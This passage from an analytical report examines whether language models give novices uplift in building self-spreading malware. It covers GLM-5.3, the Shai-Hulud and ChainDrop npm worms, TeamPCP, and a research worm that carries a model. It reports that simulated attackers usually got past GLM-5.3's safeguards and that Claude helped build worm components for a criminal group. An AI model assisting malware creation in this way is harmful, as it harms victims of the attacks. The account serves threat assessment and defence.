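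Its successor is GLM-5.3. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the maker, Z.ai, would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that attackers in their simulated tests could usually get past its safeguards. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this contrast, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also finds the model strong, ranking it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's combined measure.

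Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that these advances left little point in debating who should have access to Mythos. Schneier on Security goes further. It calls smaller open models "just as good as the frontier models" and predicts that people will pass them around like script kiddies' tools. AISI's and Barry's measurements contradict the claim that these models are just as good. A lag of several months also helps defenders if they use it to fix flaws, though it does little for machines whose owners never install the fixes.

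Even installing updates promptly may leave users exposed. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. As in RAND's retest, researchers were in charge.

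Lambert had argued in early autumn that little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He thought that even if Mythos had leaked in April, it would have looked like existing trouble speeding up rather than a new kind of danger. By the end of October, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. He was calm partly because finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and somebody still has to bring the victim to the malicious website. That is less reassuring about worms, which spread on their own, than about the Firefox attacks.

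A month without a visible disaster is weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims need time to notice. Beginners may take longer than most, because they would probably start with a commercial agent and run into its safeguards first. Claude Code runs on an ordinary computer, while the strongest open-weight models generally need expensive hardware or a hosting company.

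## Worms in software package registries and the signs of AI authorship

While researchers were testing agents on practice systems, real worms were spreading through package registries, and there is some evidence that language models helped write them. A package registry is an online library where people publish ready-made code, called packages, for other programmers to download and use. The best-known registry, npm, is for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Packages often depend on other packages, so one program can contain code from hundreds of strangers. Malware in a single popular package can therefore reach many companies.

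Criminals had planted malware in packages for years, but the worms of 2025 and 2026 spread from one programmer's packages to another's without a person directing each step. They bear more directly than any other recent malware on whether models help new people build self-propagating code.

### Shai-Hulud in September and November 2025

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025 and stole programmers' passwords and access keys. Unit 42 (2025) reported that the worm had compromised hundreds of packages, including one with millions of downloads a week.

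A second wave followed in November. Unit 42 counted more than 25,000 malicious repositories (project folders on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code) belonging to about 350 users. That is about 70 repositories per user, so the number of users is closer to a count of victims, although one programmer's keys can open a whole company's systems. The new version was also more destructive, because it tried to delete the user's files if it failed to steal anything.

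Unit 42 named no suspect for either wave, so the best evidence of the author's skill is the worm itself. Its author understood how programmers publish packages and wrote code that worked on strangers' computers. This may have been easier than writing Mirai, which had to run on many kinds of household device, because people who download from npm mostly use the same few programs to do it.

Later accounts often attribute Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, a criminal group that released several worms in 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code*, the group's code shares features with the earlier attacks. But criminals copy from one another, so the resemblance doesn't prove that TeamPCP wrote the first version.

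### What comments and emojis can show

Unit 42 judged "with moderate confidence" that a language model had generated one script in the September worm, because the script contained comments and emojis. Models tend to explain their code at length, and someone writing malware by hand has little reason to.

Unit 42's judgement applies to one script rather than the whole worm. The wording becomes firmer later on, as it does in Anthropic's account of the British ransomware seller. In the conclusion, Unit 42 says it "observed" AI-generated content in the campaign and no longer gives a level of confidence. It made no such judgement about the new files in the November wave.

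The marks are stronger evidence of AI authorship if they rarely appear in code that people write themselves. In an invented example, 60% of model-written scripts have this mix of comments and emojis, and only 6% of human-written ones do. An analyst who first thought the two kinds of author equally likely should put the chance that a model wrote the script at about 91%. If 30% of human-written scripts have the marks, the chance is only 67%. Unit 42 doesn't give these rates, so "moderate confidence" seems about right.

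The marks are also easy to remove or fake. An author can delete every comment in a few seconds. VoidLink's first analysts thought a skilled team had written it, until leaked planning files showed that an AI agent had written most of it. Flashpoint reports that TeamPCP forged authorship labels in May 2026 to blend in with AI-assisted work.

Even conclusive evidence of AI authorship would reveal little about the author's ability. Suppose 100 people each write a worm, and 90 of them are experienced and 10 are novices. All the novices use a model, and so do 72 of the experienced authors, who want to save time. If using a model always leaves a mark, 82 of the worms have one, and novices wrote 10 of those. Finding the mark therefore raises the probability that a novice wrote the worm only from 10% to about 12%.

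As more skilled programmers use coding models, signs of AI in a worm become weaker evidence that a novice wrote it. If only 30 of the 90 experienced authors had used a model, as might have been the case a few years earlier, novices would have written 10 of the 40 worms with such signs, or 25%.

The same problem arises with other malware. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a program, found in early 2026, that IBM considers "likely" to be AI-generated. Hive0163, a group that steals data on a large scale and extorts the owners, used the program. IBM treats the discovery as a sign that high-profile criminal groups are adopting AI, which is different from beginners starting to write malware.

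### TeamPCP's worms in 2026

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in March that TeamPCP had begun using a worm against companies' cloud systems by December 2025. In March 2026, the group also planted malware in Trivy, a free tool that companies use to check their software for weaknesses, and in LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. On 11 May, according to Akamai, a new wave of Shai-Hulud hit npm. It began with a popular family of packages called TanStack and spread to others linked to companies such as Mistral AI. Flashpoint counted 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages.

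Otto (2026) reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* that TeamPCP's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations. Investigators estimate that the campaign exposed over 500,000 passwords, keys and other credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. These totals include break-ins that did not depend on a worm.

CanisterWorm, one of the March worms, also seemed to be AI-written. The Hacker News (2026) reported an assessment that it was vibe-coded and noted that it made no attempt to hide what it did. In the version described there, an attacker had to start its spread by hand, so it barely qualifies as a worm.

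The evidence that TeamPCP used AI is stronger than code style, because a member confirmed it. In Forbes' *These Hackers Launched A ‘Nightmare’ Attack On AI Developers* (2026), a spokesperson calling themselves T00001B confirmed that the group had used Claude to build some of the components that helped its malware spread. Forbes verified that T00001B spoke for the group by having them post an agreed string of characters on its website. The group had also used an AI agent in the break-in at Trivy, though the spokesperson would not name the tool that found the weakness.

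T00001B's admission is the most direct public evidence that a commercial model helped with the self-spreading part of real malware. A criminal might exaggerate the use of AI to get attention, but T00001B also said that the attack "wasn't highly sophisticated at all", which someone who was boasting would be unlikely to say. The admission doesn't show how much of the self-spreading part Claude wrote, or whether the group could have managed without Claude.

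Anthropic's threat reports describe no user who built a worm, so Anthropic either did not notice the admitted requests or did not describe them as work on a worm.

### How skilled TeamPCP's members were

On 26 August 2026, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with a combined 14 offences. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had been in contact with the younger man, whom it describes as the group's leader and spokesperson. The details about him below come from that reporting and his own statements, and no court had tested them when KrebsOnSecurity published.

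He said he had grown up writing malware and entering capture-the-flag contests. KrebsOnSecurity traced accounts on criminal forums back to 2018, when he would have been about 13. A profile on a freelancing website advertised web development and secure server setup, and mentioned Python programming, mostly to run social media bots. He said he had no formal qualifications that would interest an employer, and thought he needed perhaps another five years of experience to reach a level he was comfortable with.

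This background goes beyond a novice's and is closer to that of a self-taught hobbyist, like the 17-year-old in Osaka, with several more years of practice. Other people in the group may have been more capable. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of "individually-skilled actors" gathered around one central figure. Otto adds that the security company Oligo traced the group's attacks to 2020, two years before ChatGPT. If Oligo is right, at least some members could break into computers without a chatbot, although nobody has reported that they were making worms then.

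The order of events in the following years also suggests that models sped up the work. TeamPCP already had a working worm in December 2025, three months before the worm that looked vibe-coded and the admission about Claude. But a model may have helped with the December worm too, in which case the earlier date shows only that the help began earlier.

The group's statements on the subject are hard to rely on. In *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, a member called "T" told Yalon that the group wrote its malware by hand "but also with the help of AI", and that a human did all the research into how the targeted tools worked. The published English is a machine translation from Hebrew, so the exact wording matters less than the division of labour. VoidLink's developer divided the work in a similar way.

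T also claimed that the group had affected tens of thousands of companies, far more than the roughly 1,000 organisations the police reported. The man KrebsOnSecurity interviewed put his total earnings at about $20,000, but one of the charges against him concerns criminal proceeds of at least $100,000. He said that he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March. According to KrebsOnSecurity, he used the name "T" in the group's chats, so he may be the person who spoke to Yalon after a break-in at GitHub in May, and perhaps T00001B as well. If he is both, three apparently separate statements about the group's skill and its use of AI come from one man.

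Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido who has followed TeamPCP closely, sees a larger role for language models. He told KrebsOnSecurity that there used to be a large gap between reading about an attack and carrying it out reliably. An attacker had to understand the research, adapt the code, fix what went wrong, build the supporting systems and repeat the process for other targets. He thinks language models have "compressed that gap significantly", so people can now attack on a large scale before they have learned to be careful.

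TeamPCP fits this description in some ways. Forbes reports that somebody quickly discovered the malicious version of LiteLLM because it crashed their computer. T00001B also said that the group had released malware that wiped computers in Iran partly to test its code, whereas a careful author would have tested it on their own machines.

But careless criminals existed before language models, as de Wit showed with his kit in 2001. Eriksen's account would be more convincing with evidence of what TeamPCP's members tried and failed to do before they had models. T told Yalon that he had spent a long time "writing malware and failing", but didn't say whether he stopped failing because of AI, practice or better colleagues.

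In *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) talks to two more sceptical researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. They think that making effective malware with AI still takes expertise and that attackers with little skill get poor results. Eriksen could accept this, because the gap he describes matters less for beginners who can't follow published research than for people who can follow it but would once have got stuck turning it into a working campaign. The alleged leader of TeamPCP seems to have been such a person.

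### The release of the source code in May 2026

On 12 May 2026, the day after the TanStack attack, the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared online. SecurityWeek reports that TeamPCP released it with detailed instructions and a message encouraging others to use it. The group and a criminal forum also announced a contest with a prize of $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest attack using the worm. KrebsOnSecurity confirms the release and the contest.

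The prize was small for a crime that can lead to years in prison. Dataminr, a security company quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, thinks the contest was really a way to find talented people and buy the access they had gained. TeamPCP compared the prize to a participation trophy and promised much more for good results. A group that expected beginners to do well with the code might have had less need to search for talent.

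SecurityWeek suggests that copycats would also benefit TeamPCP by making its own attacks harder to recognise. KrebsOnSecurity suspected a similar motive when Mirai's author published his code in 2016. TeamPCP's release gave anyone who found the code a worm that had already worked on other people's computers, along with directions for using it. Anyone who can program can also change every part of it, which no user of the Kournikova kit could do.

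T told Yalon that a child with a language model still could not reproduce the group's attacks, even though the source code and the investigators' reports were public. T had an obvious interest in saying so, like the malware author on Dread who admitted he was protecting his job. The copies that followed the release partly test the claim.

### Who made the copies

The first copies of Shai-Hulud appeared on npm within days, according to Mondoo, a security company. One attacker uploaded four malicious packages from a single account. One package was an almost word-for-word copy of Shai-Hulud that connected to the attacker's own server, and the attacker also included software that adds infected machines to a botnet. The four packages together had about 2,600 downloads a week. Mondoo considers the speed of the copying more important than the small number.

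This attacker may have had little programming skill, since the worm was nearly unchanged. But an expert would also have had little reason to change code that already worked. The attacker also set up a server and obtained botnet software, which suggests some experience, or at least a willingness to follow instructions. SecurityWeek, citing the security company Ox, reports that other attackers were by then modifying the code for new attacks. They presumably knew some programming or used a model to make the changes.

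A much larger outbreak came in August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* describes ChainDrop as a variant of Shai-Hulud, which Aikido had discovered. On the same day, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported just over 400 packages. The two counts may come from different stages of the outbreak, or one may include several versions of the same package. The two billion monthly installs measure how popular the packages were, not how many people received the worm, since most of those installs would be of clean versions.

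ChainDrop's attackers had taken over the accounts of people who made popular packages, while the copier in May had published new packages that few people wanted. This difference probably explains much more of the gap in scale than any improvement to the worm's code. Free source code therefore doesn't give a beginner the access to popular packages that let the big outbreaks spread so widely.

It is unclear who was behind ChainDrop. If newcomers made it from the released code, ChainDrop would be strong evidence that published code can enable them to cause a large outbreak. But TeamPCP's own members could have been responsible, since the arrests in Australia came three weeks later. An experienced group that had never made a worm before could also have been responsible, and the code would have given it a head start, as Mirai's code did for Daniel Kaye.

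*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a fourth case, in which Aikido found Shai-Hulud in four releases of npm packages in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days. Researchers had already documented this version of the malware, so whoever published it did not need new code or a model to write it.

These cases give T's claim some support. Copying the worm was easy, but the copier known to have left it nearly unchanged reached few people, and the attack that reached many began with access to popular packages. The cases don't test the claim properly, though, because it was about a child with a language model, and the copiers' ages, training and tools are unknown.

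### Released code compared with language models

The released code is a better starting point than asking a chatbot to write a worm from scratch, for someone who wants a registry worm but cannot write one. The code has already spread on a real registry, so the copier doesn't have to judge whether it works.

The release also changed the baseline for measuring a model's uplift. Before 12 May 2026, there was no public source code for a worm like Shai-Hulud, so a beginner who produced one with a chatbot would have gained a lot from the chatbot's help. After that date, the same beginner could have downloaded the worm, and the chatbot would have added only help with using it, which might include explaining the instructions, setting up the server or fixing a mistake. A threat report describing the beginner's conversations would look much the same before and after the release.

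Models should help copiers more as defenders adapt to the published code. A copier who can't program is as limited by that code as de Wit was by his kit, unless a model can suggest changes. KrebsOnSecurity reports that in late July GitHub introduced a three-day delay before one of its tools fetches new versions of packages, which gives people time to find malware in them. Other registries and programming tools added similar delays during the year. Eriksen has called Shai-Hulud the "best thing to happen to supply chain security" because it forced these changes.

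This was less necessary than one might expect, at least by September, when the documented version of Shai-Hulud got past npm's malware scanning. But a copy that gets onto the registry can still fail to spread. Woollacott reports four releases, compared with hundreds of packages in the original outbreak.

A model can also help less skilled attackers indirectly, through code that others release. If Claude saved TeamPCP time on its worm, the direct benefit went to people who could already attack companies. Once the group published its code, people who could not write a worm had one. The publication caused most of this entry effect, but a model may have contributed by helping the group finish sooner or build something it would otherwise have abandoned. The size of that contribution depends on what TeamPCP could have written without Claude, which is unknown. No one has shown that the released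 version includes the parts Claude built.

### A prototype worm that carries a model

In June 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at the University of Toronto had built a different kind of AI worm, in which a language model is part of the malware itself. According to *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), the worm uses a freely available model to look for a way into each new machine, whereas older worms could only follow their designer's instructions. The researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment and did not disclose which model they used. The worm is evidence about what future worms might do, particularly on machines their designers have never seen. But because specialists built it, it provides little evidence about whether a novice could build a worm with a model's help.
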